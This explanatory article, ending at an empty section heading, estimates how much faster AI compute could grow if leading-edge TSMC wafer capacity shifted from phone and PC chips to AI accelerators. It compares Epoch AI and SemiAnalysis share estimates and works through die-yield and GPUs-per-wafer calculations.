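# Moving leading-edge chip capacity from phones and PCs to AI: how much faster could AI compute grow?

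## What does it mean to move chip capacity from phones and PCs to AI?

A handful of factories make the world's most advanced computer chips. The same factory can make both processors for smartphones and PCs and accelerators, the chips that run AI computations in data centers, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The supply of accelerators can therefore grow without any new factories if AI companies buy a larger share of the existing factories' output.

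"Moving capacity" means using factory time that would have gone to phone and PC chips to make AI accelerators instead. The machines can stay where they are. How much AI computing power the world could gain this way depends on how factories make chips and on what an accelerator needs besides its main piece of silicon.

### From wafer to chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of almost pure silicon that is 300 mm across in advanced factories. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how machines lay a thin film of material on the disc and coat it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines wash and etch away material so that the pattern remains. Finally, a beam of ions adjusts how well parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The factory repeats these steps for each layer, up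 to 100 times for a modern chip according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers.

At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces, or dies. Li notes that some wafers hold thousands of dies and others just a few dozen. Accelerator dies are large, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates dozens of usable ones per wafer in the *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The industry measures capacity in wafers per month because a count of chips would mix very small products with very large ones.

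The same factory can make phone processors and AI accelerators because a chip's design is contained in its masks, plates that each carry the blueprint of one layer. ASML explains that the lithography machine shines light through the mask, shrinks the image onto the wafer, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. The same machines can print a different chip with a different set of masks. Design and manufacturing are also split between companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced manufacturing, is a foundry, which means it makes chips under contract for other firms. Nvidia, AMD and the phone-chip designer Qualcomm focus on design and own no such factories.

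But the masks must suit the manufacturing process, and processes come in generations called nodes. Names such as "3 nanometer" identify a generation, not the size of every feature on the chip, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. "Leading-edge capacity" here covers TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm families (N5, N3 and N2) and their few rivals. Chips sold as "4 nm" belong to N5. A design for one node cannot be manufactured on another without changes, so AI can use phone capacity immediately only where both kinds of chip use the same node.

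AI chips and phone chips often use the same manufacturing processes. Epoch AI places Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on 4 nm versions of TSMC's N5 process, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 on 3 nm. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, listed smartphones, AI and other high-performance computing, cars and connected devices among the users of N3. He said both phone and AI customers were driving demand for N2.

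### What an accelerator needs besides logic

The dies described so far are logic dies, which do the calculating. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the logic die. The stacks hold data and supply it to the logic die fast enough to keep it calculating. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The logic and memory then have to be combined into one component. TSMC does this with a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic and the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

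Phones and PCs can give up logic wafers to AI but little HBM or CoWoS capacity, because almost all of both already goes to AI. Epoch AI calls logic wafers a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because AI chip designers could raise their share by outbidding other customers, whereas a shortage of memory or packaging would have left them waiting for new capacity. If a phone maker gives up a wafer, its dies can become finished accelerators only when there is enough memory and packaging for them, and until then they have to be stored.

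### Three factors and their delays

A simple identity connects the factory to the amount of AI computing power it yields:

AI compute made per year = leading-edge wafers per year × AI share × compute per wafer

Leading-edge wafers per year is the total output for all customers. The AI share is the fraction of those wafers used for AI. Compute per wafer is the number of working accelerators from each wafer multiplied by the computing power of each accelerator. Multiplying these three quantities gives the computing power that factories add in a year, which does not include accelerators already in data centers.

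The share and the compute per wafer have to use the same definition of "AI". Besides accelerators, an AI data center contains ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking chips, many of which also come from leading-edge wafers. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands, were bringing CPUs back into demand in AI data centers. Some N3 wafers become the base layers of HBM stacks. An analyst who counts all this silicon gets a higher AI share than one who counts only accelerators, but has to spread the same computing power over more wafers. Combining the broader share with the compute per accelerator wafer would overstate the result. Such differences in definition explain part of the wide spread in published estimates of AI's share.

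Because the factors multiply, a gain in one scales up the gains in the others. If wafer output rises by 50%, AI's share of it doubles, and compute per wafer rises by 20%, then AI compute grows to 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6 times its original level. The factors grow in different ways, and some take much longer to increase than others.

Building more factories increases the number of wafers, but slowly. On TSMC's April call, Wei said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC also gets some extra wafers from its existing factories by raising productivity, which doesn't take as long.

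Better chips raise the compute per wafer. A new node does this by fitting more transistors into the same area and by making them faster or less power-hungry. Wei said in July that developing a node such as A14, the successor to N2, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Work on successive nodes overlaps, so a new one arrives about every three years. N3 went into volume production in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and TSMC schedules A14 for 2028. The gain from each step is moderate. TSMC expects A14 to run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more density. Designers can also improve an accelerator without a new node, as Nvidia did when it went from Hopper to Blackwell within the N5 family.

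Giving AI a larger share of existing chip capacity can take effect sooner than other ways of making more AI chips. Li says that making a wafer with working chips can take more than three months. Epoch AI assumes roughly ten more weeks between finishing the logic wafer and shipping the accelerator, including testing and about eight weeks of packaging and final assembly. The total is about half a year if the accelerator's design is ready for the node, the factory has agreed to the change, and memory and packaging are available. Even if meeting these conditions adds several months, shifting capacity is still much faster than building a new factory.

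### Reallocation and displacement

Any rise in AI's share of leading-edge wafers counts as reallocation, whatever the cause. That share can rise even while phones and PCs get more wafers, if AI's supply grows faster than theirs.

Suppose the world's leading-edge factories make 100 wafers a year, of which 10 are for AI. Some years later they make 150, of which 30 are for AI. AI's share has doubled from 10% to 20%, and its number of wafers has tripled. The number for other uses has still grown by a third, from 90 to 120, because only 20 of the 50 added wafers went to AI.

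Reallocation still contributed to AI's growth in this case. If AI's share had stayed at 10%, it would have received 15 of the 150 wafers. It received another 15 because its share rose, and those wafers would otherwise have gone to other users. Phone and PC makers got more wafers than before, but fewer than they would have if the shares hadn't changed.

Displacement is the stronger case, in which the absolute number of wafers for phones and PCs falls. The table compares it with the milder cases and groups all non-AI users together as makers of phone and PC chips.

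| Invented case | All wafers | AI wafers | Other wafers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both groups gain | 150 | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| AI takes all the new capacity | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Displacement with growth | 150 | 80 | 70 | 53% |
| Displacement without growth | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If total output grows by half, AI's share can rise from 10% to 40% without reducing the number of wafers other users receive. Other users receive total output multiplied by one minus the AI share. If total output grows by a factor G while the AI share goes from s₀ to s₁, AI displaces other users only when G × (1 − s₁) is smaller than 1 − s₀. The faster output grows, the more AI's share can rise without displacement. If output does not grow, any increase for AI reduces the supply to other users by the same amount.

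TSMC's results show that smartphones' share of revenue can fall whether or not smartphone revenue itself falls. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphone revenue rose 10% on the previous quarter, but its share of the total slipped to 21% because other sales grew faster, Market Business News reported. In the second quarter, by TSMC's own figures, smartphone revenue fell 4% and its share also declined, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI and other uses, rose 20%. Even the second-quarter fall in revenue does not prove that phone makers received fewer wafers, since prices and the mix of products also affect revenue.

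Phone wafer volumes can also fall without AI companies outbidding anyone. Wei told investors in July that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were weighing on consumer and price-sensitive markets. A phone maker that expects weaker sales may order fewer wafers, and AI designers may use the freed capacity. This would still count as displacement, which is defined by quantities, regardless of motive.

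Shortages are similarly hard to interpret. A company can run short because it receives fewer wafers than before, or because it receives more but not enough to meet demand, and only wafer counts would distinguish the two. In August, Liu (2026) reported in *Apple says advanced-node capacity tightens amid 2nm race* that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, regarded the shortage of advanced capacity for phone processors as the biggest limit on the company's expansion. Apple had just had its best third fiscal quarter ever when Cook spoke. By November the constraint was easing as more Apple products moved to 2 nm, according to Chen (2026) in *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*.

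### A higher level, and faster growth for a time

The AI share of wafers cannot exceed 100%, while the identity sets no fixed upper limit on total wafer output or compute per wafer. Reallocation can therefore multiply AI output by at most one divided by the starting share, which is tenfold from a share of 10%, fivefold from 20%, and twofold from 50%. The practical limit is lower because other users will keep some wafers.

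Because of this limit, reallocation raises the level of AI output permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. The yearly growth factor of AI compute is the product of the growth factors of total wafers, AI's share of those wafers, and compute per wafer. Once the share stops rising, its growth factor is 1, so it adds nothing more to growth.

In another hypothetical case, total wafer output grows 20% a year and compute per wafer grows 30%, so AI compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year if AI's share of wafers stayed constant. Instead, that share starts at 10% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%.

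| Year | AI share | Wafers for other users | Growth of AI compute in the year | AI compute made | AI compute made if the share stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 96 | 3.12× | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 86 | 3.12× | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 80% | 35 | 3.12× | 30.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 1.95× | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 1.56× | 92.4 | 9.2 |

For three years, AI compute grows at twice its underlying factor. In the fourth year, the last of the reserve raises growth to 1.25 times that factor, and in the fifth, growth returns to the underlying factor. From the fourth year, AI output is ten times what it would have been with an unchanged share, for as long as AI keeps all the wafers. Other users gain slightly in the first year but lose from the second, so reallocation starts to displace them well before the reserve runs out.

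A slower shift would reach the same tenfold level later. If the share doubled every two years, the boost to annual growth would be smaller but would last between six and seven years instead of a little over three. Someone who saw only the first few years of either path could easily mistake the temporary growth rate for the lasting one.

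## What share of leading-edge wafers does AI already use?

AI accelerators used about a tenth of the world's N3 and N5 wafers in 2025. For 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates AI's share of N3 alone at just under 60%. The two figures are compatible because they cover different years, nodes and kinds of chip. The 2026 figure is equivalent to roughly a third of N3 and N5 wafers combined. If AI took all the capacity, its output could grow tenfold from a 10% share but only 1.7-fold from a 60% share.

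### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

TSMC's quarterly results give revenue by node and by broad type of use, but not the number of wafers used for AI, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers the world's factories sold and how many of those the four largest US accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) needed for their chips.

Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3. At Epoch AI's median price of $20,000, that is about 400,000 wafers. Other companies also manufacture at these nodes, so Epoch AI then divides by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity and gets about 445,000. It uses a lower median price of $17,500 for N5. Adding up the quarters gives the totals below.

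| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers worldwide | 0.79 million | 1.42 million |
| N5 wafers worldwide | 1.70 million | 2.41 million |
| Total | 2.50 million | 3.83 million |
| Share used by the four designers | about 7.1% | about 10% |
| Wafers this implies | 0.18 million | 0.38 million |

On the demand side, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators of each type the designers sold, mostly from company revenue. It then works out how many wafers those accelerators required:

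Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)

Suppose a wafer has room for the dies of 30 accelerators, 70% of the dies work, and 97% of the accelerators survive packaging. The wafer then yields about 20 accelerators, so a million accelerators need about 49,000 wafers. These inputs are invented, but the 70% is within the range of 50% to 85% that Epoch AI gives for typical die yields at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end.

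The sales figures need two corrections before they can be compared with supply. The first is for timing. An accelerator ships roughly ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, so Epoch AI assigns 77% of each quarter's wafer demand to the previous quarter.

The other correction is for chips that used wafers but had not been sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including finished GPUs, parts and half-built products. Epoch AI estimates how much of this belonged to GPUs and uses their manufacturing cost to convert it into a number of chips. It also adds back 600,000 to 700,000 H20 GPUs that US export restrictions had left unsold in 2025. Google and Amazon rely on outside partners to make their chips, so unfinished ones do not appear in their own accounts. Epoch AI infers the number of these from its estimates of sales in early 2026. Those estimates are very uncertain.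 The one for Google is 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

Wafer prices, yields and time lags are also uncertain, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses a simulation that repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is its 90% interval.

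Nvidia accounts for most of the total, using 5.4% of all wafers in 2024 and 7.4% in 2025. Epoch AI describes the combined 10% as a share of TSMC's capacity, but its numbers fit a share of world supply better. The four designers spent an estimated $7.0 billion on logic wafers in 2025, enough to buy 370,000 to 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's prices. That is about 10% of the world total and 11% of TSMC's output.

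Errors in the supply estimate are unlikely to change AI's share much. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's 2025 N3 shipments at 1.19 million wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 1.28 million. Using the lower count would raise AI's share by about 0.3 percentage points. If TSMC's share of world capacity were 85% or 95% instead of 90%, AI's share would change by about half a percentage point.

The demand side may have a larger omission, because Epoch AI does not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several smaller accelerator designers. Most of them could add only a limited amount because they need advanced packaging, and the four tracked companies used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Even if other accelerator designers had used all the rest, with as many logic wafers per unit of packaging as the tracked companies, AI's share would have been about 11.5% of leading-edge wafers. This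 upper bound does not cover accelerators that do not need CoWoS.

### Why another Epoch AI figure is 12%

In a separate data insight, Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers accounted for about 12% of 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. This figure differs mainly because Epoch counts supply over a different period.

The 12% calculation compares chips shipped in 2025 with wafer production at the time those chips were being made. It assumes a lag of 16 weeks from making the logic dies to shipping the accelerator, so the relevant supply runs roughly from September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch AI approximates this supply as one third of 2024's wafer production plus two thirds of 2025's, which gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For the 10% figure, Epoch AI instead uses wafer supply from calendar 2025 and applies a ten-week lag to count chips in the quarter when TSMC finished their wafers.

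The earlier window contains fewer wafers because output was growing quickly. Twelve percent of its midpoint estimate is about 400,000 wafers, slightly more than the 380,000 behind the 10% figure. Those 400,000 wafers would be 10.5% of calendar 2025's 3.83 million. The choice of window therefore explains about three quarters of the gap, and rounding and a different treatment of inventory could account for the rest. The 10% figure is better for calendar 2025 because its supply and demand are both dated by when the wafers were finished.

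### SemiAnalysis's estimate for N3

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) produced the much higher figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which SemiAnalysis published in March. They compared a model of wafer demand for AI hardware with a model of TSMC's capacity, and expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

TSMC began shipping N3 chips for revenue in 2023, and until 2026 they went mainly into phones, PCs and other consumer electronics. All the main AI accelerator families then began moving to N3 within a short time. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350X already used N3 when production of Amazon's Trainium3 began in early 2026, and Nvidia is switching from its Blackwell GPUs to Rubin, a new generation made on N3.

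Chiam and colleagues' figure includes more than accelerators. Nvidia's Vera, the host processor that works alongside Rubin GPUs, also uses N3, as do several of the switches that connect accelerators and some of the chips that process signals for optical cables. The Decoder's article on the analysis, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), attributes the whole 86% to "AI accelerators" in its opening line, which makes their share look larger than SemiAnalysis's figure supports.

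The rise to 86% is partly due to phone makers' existing plans to move their newest processors to N2, which would lower their share of N3 even without a shortage. Chiam and colleagues think tight supply is speeding up that move, and they doubt that TSMC can fully meet demand for the consumer products that stay on N3. The rise in AI's share of N3 overstates how much capacity phones are losing, because some of their production is moving to a newer node.

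### Putting the figures on the same basis

The table shows the published shares alongside versions recalculated for other nodes. The next paragraphs explain the calculations.

| Year | Nodes | Chips counted as AI | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | N3 and N5 | Accelerators from four designers | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | N5 only | Accelerators from four designers | 12–16% | Calculated |
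| 2025 | N3 only | Accelerators from four designers | at most about 7% | Calculated |
| 2026 | N3 only | Accelerators, host processors, networking | just under 60% | Chiam and colleagues |
| 2026 | N3 and N5 | Mostly as above | about a third | Calculated |
| 2027 | N3 only | Accelerators, host processors, networking | 86% | Chiam and colleagues |

Including N5 raised Epoch AI's figure for 2025, because AI used a larger share of N5 wafers than of N3 wafers. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both use N5, so none of Nvidia's 7.4 percentage points came from N3. The other three designers accounted for the remaining 2.6 points, or about 100,000 wafers, and some of those were N5 wafers for TPU v6 and Trainium2. Even if all 100,000 had been N3 wafers, they would have made up only 7% of that node's 1.42 million. AI's share of N5 was at least 12%, from Nvidia alone, and at most 16%, if the other three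 designers had used only N5.

AI's share of N3 wafers went from at most 7% in 2025, counting only accelerators, to just under 60% in 2026, counting a wider set of chips. Most of that increase is a real change rather than an effect of the wider count, and a large part of the change comes from accelerators moving from one leading-edge node to another. When Nvidia replaces a Blackwell GPU with a Rubin GPU, it uses more N3 capacity but less N5 capacity, so AI's share of all leading-edge wafers rises much less than its share of N3.

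Converting the 60% to cover both nodes requires knowing the relative sizes of N3 and N5. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that N5 brought in 36% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and N3 25%. By the third quarter, N5 had fallen to 28% and N3 had risen to 33%. Over the first three quarters, TSMC earned about 8% more from N5 than from N3. At Epoch AI's median prices, this means roughly 45% of the wafers were N3 and 55% N5.

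If "just under 60%" means 58%, AI's N3 wafers alone would be 58% × 45%, or 26% of the two nodes combined. AI also still uses N5, since Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell GPUs than Rubin GPUs in 2026. If AI's share of N5 stayed at 12–16%, that would add about 7 to 9 points, bringing the total to about a third. The total would be about 30% if that share had halved since 2025, and about 41% if it had doubled. These estimates cover only TSMC's wafers, so the comparable figure for 2025 is 11%.

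The wider definition of AI, which includes host processors and networking chips, accounts for some of the increase from 11% to a third. If, for illustration, those chips used a fifth of AI's N3 wafers, accelerators alone would still use about 28% of N3 and N5 wafers. The wider definition would explain much of the increase only if those chips used a very large part of AI's wafers.

An estimate based on packaging capacity is lower for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 0.38 million logic wafers and 0.56 million CoWoS wafers in 2025. It also collected industry figures that imply about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026. At the same ratio of logic to CoWoS wafers, accelerators would need about 0.7 million logic wafers that year.

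TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Wedbush that TSMC started 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. This suggests about 1.9 million N3 wafers for the year, or about 4.2 million wafers including N5. Accelerators would then account for about a sixth of that total.

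Several things could explain why this is so far below 28%. New accelerators may contain more logic for each unit of packaging, and companies other than TSMC package some of them. TSMC may also be finishing wafers in late 2026 for accelerators that it will package in 2027. Or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated AI's demand for wafers. The available figures don't show which explanation matters most, so a range from a sixth to a little under 30% is reasonable for accelerators alone in 2026.

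The two sets of figures also rest on evidence of different quality. Epoch AI worked backward from revenue and inventory that companies had already reported. SemiAnalysis was forecasting most of 2026 and all of 2027, and its forecasts were changing quickly. In January, Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026) predicted in SemiAnalysis's *Apple-TSMC* that Nvidia would overtake Apple in N3 wafers by the fourth quarter of 2027. By March, SemiAnalysis expected all non-AI customers together to have only 14% of N3 in 2027, which would almost certainly require Nvidia to overtake Apple well before the end of that year. The 86% is best read as a projection that depends on TSMC's expansion and on how quickly phones leave N3.

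### What TSMC's results from the second half of 2026 add

TSMC's recent results are consistent with a large rise in AI's share but are not enough to confirm the 60%. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an analyst he could not give a specific number for how growth would divide between accelerators and CPUs. He said TSMC was working with its customers to allocate wafers so that the supply of CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators stayed in balance. Moving wafers from accelerators to the CPUs in AI data centers would lower AI's share under Epoch AI's definition but leave it about the same under SemiAnalysis's.

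The closest published measure is high-performance computing's share of TSMC's revenue, which Market Business News reports was 68% in the third quarter. This differs from AI's share of leading-edge wafers because it measures revenue instead of wafers and includes older nodes. The category also includes Apple's chips for Macs and iPads, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

Nearly all of TSMC's year-on-year revenue growth came from high-performance computing, the category that contains AI. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports that this category rose from 57% to 68% of TSMC's revenue in a year, while smartphones fell from 30% to 21%. Total revenue grew by 41% in dollars over the same period. Smartphone revenue therefore stayed almost flat, at just under $10 billion a quarter, while high-performance computing revenue rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion. If TSMC charged more per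 wafer than a year earlier, phone makers received fewer wafers for the same money.

Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor SemiAnalysis's N3 figures include N2. The node brought in 8% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. That was about 12% of revenue from the three leading-edge families. Including N2 at that percentage would lower AI's one-third share by only about four points, even if AI had used no N2 wafers.

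AI does use some N2 capacity, however. AMD's MI400 accelerator uses N2 for its main computing dies and N3 for other parts. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 48% of the combined capacity of N2 and a related node called A16, and they describe this as the first time in a decade that Apple has not dominated a new node. They expect phones to skip A16, which supplies power through the back of the chip, a design that suits data-center processors.

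TSMC expects the N2 family's output to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's October investor call. A count limited to N3 and N5 would then miss much of the capacity that phones are moving to, and so understate consumer production.

### Who uses the other wafers?

The 90% of wafers that Epoch AI did not assign to its four designers in 2025 were not spare. Epoch AI calculated supply from TSMC's revenue, plus an allowance for other manufacturers, so customers had paid for the TSMC wafers in that 90%.

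Apple was the largest of those customers. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that in 2025 it spent $9.7 billion on wafers for its A-series chips, which go mainly into iPhones, and $4.9 billion on wafers for its M-series chips, which go into Macs and iPads. Together that equals about 23% of TSMC's revenue from N3 and N5 wafers. The A-series wafers alone cost more than all the logic wafers for the four accelerator designers, which Epoch AI estimates cost $7.0 billion. The difference was larger on N3, where Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more of the node than the four designers combined.

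Other phone and PC companies use the same nodes. Chiam and colleagues list Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity phone processors among the N3 products, along with Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC chips. AMD also makes PC processors on leading-edge nodes. But some non-AI wafers are used for products other than phones and PCs, including AMD's EPYC server processors, some MediaTek car chips made on N3, and networking chips for ordinary data centers.

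TSMC's smartphone revenue sets an upper limit on phones' share of its leading-edge wafer revenue. Smartphones brought in about 29% of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or $35 billion. If all of that had come from N3 and N5 wafers, phones would have accounted for 56% of revenue from those nodes. The real share was lower, because phones also contain many chips from older nodes and some of the revenue pays for packaging. For the third quarter of 2026, the same calculation gives a limit of about 36% with N2 included. This assumes that wafers still bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, as Epoch AI's figures imply for late 2025.

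There is no similar limit for PCs because TSMC reports them together with AI and servers. The consumer share of N3 and N5 in 2025 was at least the 23% that Apple used, and probably well above that once Qualcomm, MediaTek and the PC makers are included. It was also clearly below the 90% that accelerators did not use.

The split is somewhat clearer for N3 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones would use 437,000 N3 wafers that year. If TSMC makes about 1.9 million, phones would take 23% of them. With AI at 58%, the remaining 19%, or about 360,000 wafers, would go mostly to PC and server processors.

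Some of those server processors may be hard to give up for AI, because AI agents run on CPUs as well as accelerators. Consumer chips therefore use between 23% and about 42% of N3 capacity, or 0.44 to 0.8 million wafers a year. The N5 capacity used for consumer chips could also go to AI, but designers of N3 accelerators such as Rubin can use it only if they redesign their chips or TSMC converts the production lines. In July, Wei said TSMC was already converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to make N3 wafers.

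## How many working accelerators would the freed wafers make?

Phone makers were due to use about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which would fill roughly 2 gigawatts of data centers. That is around a tenth of the 20 or so gigawatts that American data centers were on course to add that year. The gain also depends on memory, because each Rubin GPU needs a large amount of HBM, and by late 2025 AI companies were already buying almost all the HBM available.

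### From a wafer to a working accelerator

The number of accelerators that a batch of wafers yields is:

Accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

This is Epoch AI's wafer formula, rearranged to give the number of working accelerators. Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of accelerators that survive packaging.

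The number of working accelerators depends heavily on die size. A single die can measure at most 26 by 33 mm, according to SemiAnalysis founder Patel in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Chipmakers call this the reticle limit ("reticle" is another name for the mask). Nvidia builds each Rubin GPU from two dies at that limit, each around 800 mm² according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Phone processors are much smaller, and the comparison here assumes a round 100 mm².

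A round wafer wastes more of its area on large dies than on small ones, because a die that crosses the edge is useless. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is lost, which leaves a circle with a radius of 147 mm. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies inside it is:

Dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

Here r is the usable radius and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. This gives 679 − 65 = 614 dies for the phone processor and 85 − 23 = 62 for the accelerator. The accelerator die is eight times as large, but a wafer holds only about a tenth as many because the edge cuts off a larger share of them.

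Defects widen the difference. Suppose a finished wafer has one fatal defect for every 20 cm² on average, or about 34 in its usable area. On a wafer of phone processors, those 34 defects ruin about 30 of the 614 dies, or 5%. On a wafer with only 62 dies, the same defects hit about a third of them, even though some dies take more than one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape is:

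Die yield = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per unit of area, here 0.05 per cm². The yield is 95% for the phone processor and 67% for the accelerator die. The accelerator die has eight times the area, so all eight patches the size of a phone processor must be free of defects, and its yield is the phone processor's yield raised to the eighth power. Large dies also lose more yield when defects increase. If D doubled, the phone processor's yield would fall to 90% and the accelerator die's to 45%.

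The 67% lies within Epoch AI's range for advanced nodes. Designers can get more working chips than the simple formula predicts by building in spare parts. For example, Nvidia's Vera processor has 91 cores on the die but uses only 88 (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*), so a defect in one core need not ruin the whole die.

Packaging causes a further loss, because when a package fails, the working logic dies and memory inside it are lost too. Epoch AI assumes 95% to 99% of packages work for the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer for CoWoS-L, the version TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

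| | Phone processor | Large accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 100 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 614 | 62 |
| Die yield | 95% | 67% |
| Working dies per wafer | 584 | 41 |
| Dies per product | 1 | 2 |
| Packaging yield (assumed) | 99% | 95% |
| Products per wafer | about 580 | about 20 |

On these assumptions, making one accelerator means making about 29 fewer phone processors. The accelerator's two dies take up the area of only 16 phone processors. Losses at the edge of the wafer, from defects and in packaging account for the difference.

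### The yield from phone wafers in 2026

Chiam and colleagues calculated what AI would gain if TSMC moved 5% of the 437,000 smartphone wafers to accelerators or, in a more extreme scenario, 25%. The table adds an extrapolation to all of the wafers and converts each amount into gigawatts, the usual measure of data-center size, using Patel's estimate that a gigawatt of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 N3 wafers.

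| Phone wafers moved | N3 wafers | Rubin GPUs | or TPU v7s | Gigawatts of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million | 0.4 |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million | 2 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 437,000 | about 2.8 million | about 6 million | 8 |

The GPU and TPU columns are alternatives, since the same wafer can't make both. The TPU count is higher because each TPU takes less than half as much N3 silicon as a GPU, so it doesn't mean more computing power.

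Chiam and colleagues' figures give six to seven Rubin GPUs per wafer, about a third of the 20 in the worked example. A likely reason is that the processors and switches around each GPU also use N3. Chu and colleagues describe a standard rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips that connect the GPUs. Each Vera's main die is also at the reticle limit. If a switch chip is as large as a Vera die, each GPU accounts for three large dies instead of two, and a wafer supplies about 13 GPUs with their share of processors and switches.

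The rest of the gap could come from low early yields and from smaller chips. If only half of the large dies worked, the wafer would supply about 10 GPUs. Each GPU also has two network chips, and the package has separate chiplets for input and output. Larger switches and optical signal processing chips connect the racks. Patel expects most of Nvidia's networking chips to be on N3 by the end of 2026. The wafer area these smaller chips take is uncertain, so six or seven GPUs per wafer is plausible but unconfirmed.

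Nvidia's specifications provide a partial check. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is 7.3 GPUs per wafer. It allows 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else in the building. Chu and colleagues report that the GPU alone draws up to 1,800 watts at one default setting and 2,300 at the other, so Nvidia probably assumed the lower one. The higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20%, which would reduce the count to about 330,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 6.1 per wafer.

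Chiam and colleagues' figure of about 6.4 falls between these two results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Patel's wafer count comes from the same firm as the scenarios, and only the number of GPUs per megawatt comes from outside the firm.

For AI compute, six or seven is the more useful figure. A wafer used only for GPU dies would yield more of them, but the GPUs could not run without processors and switches, which other N3 wafers would have to supply. The figure of six or seven also matches SemiAnalysis's broad definition of AI's share.

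### A tenth of the capacity added in 2026

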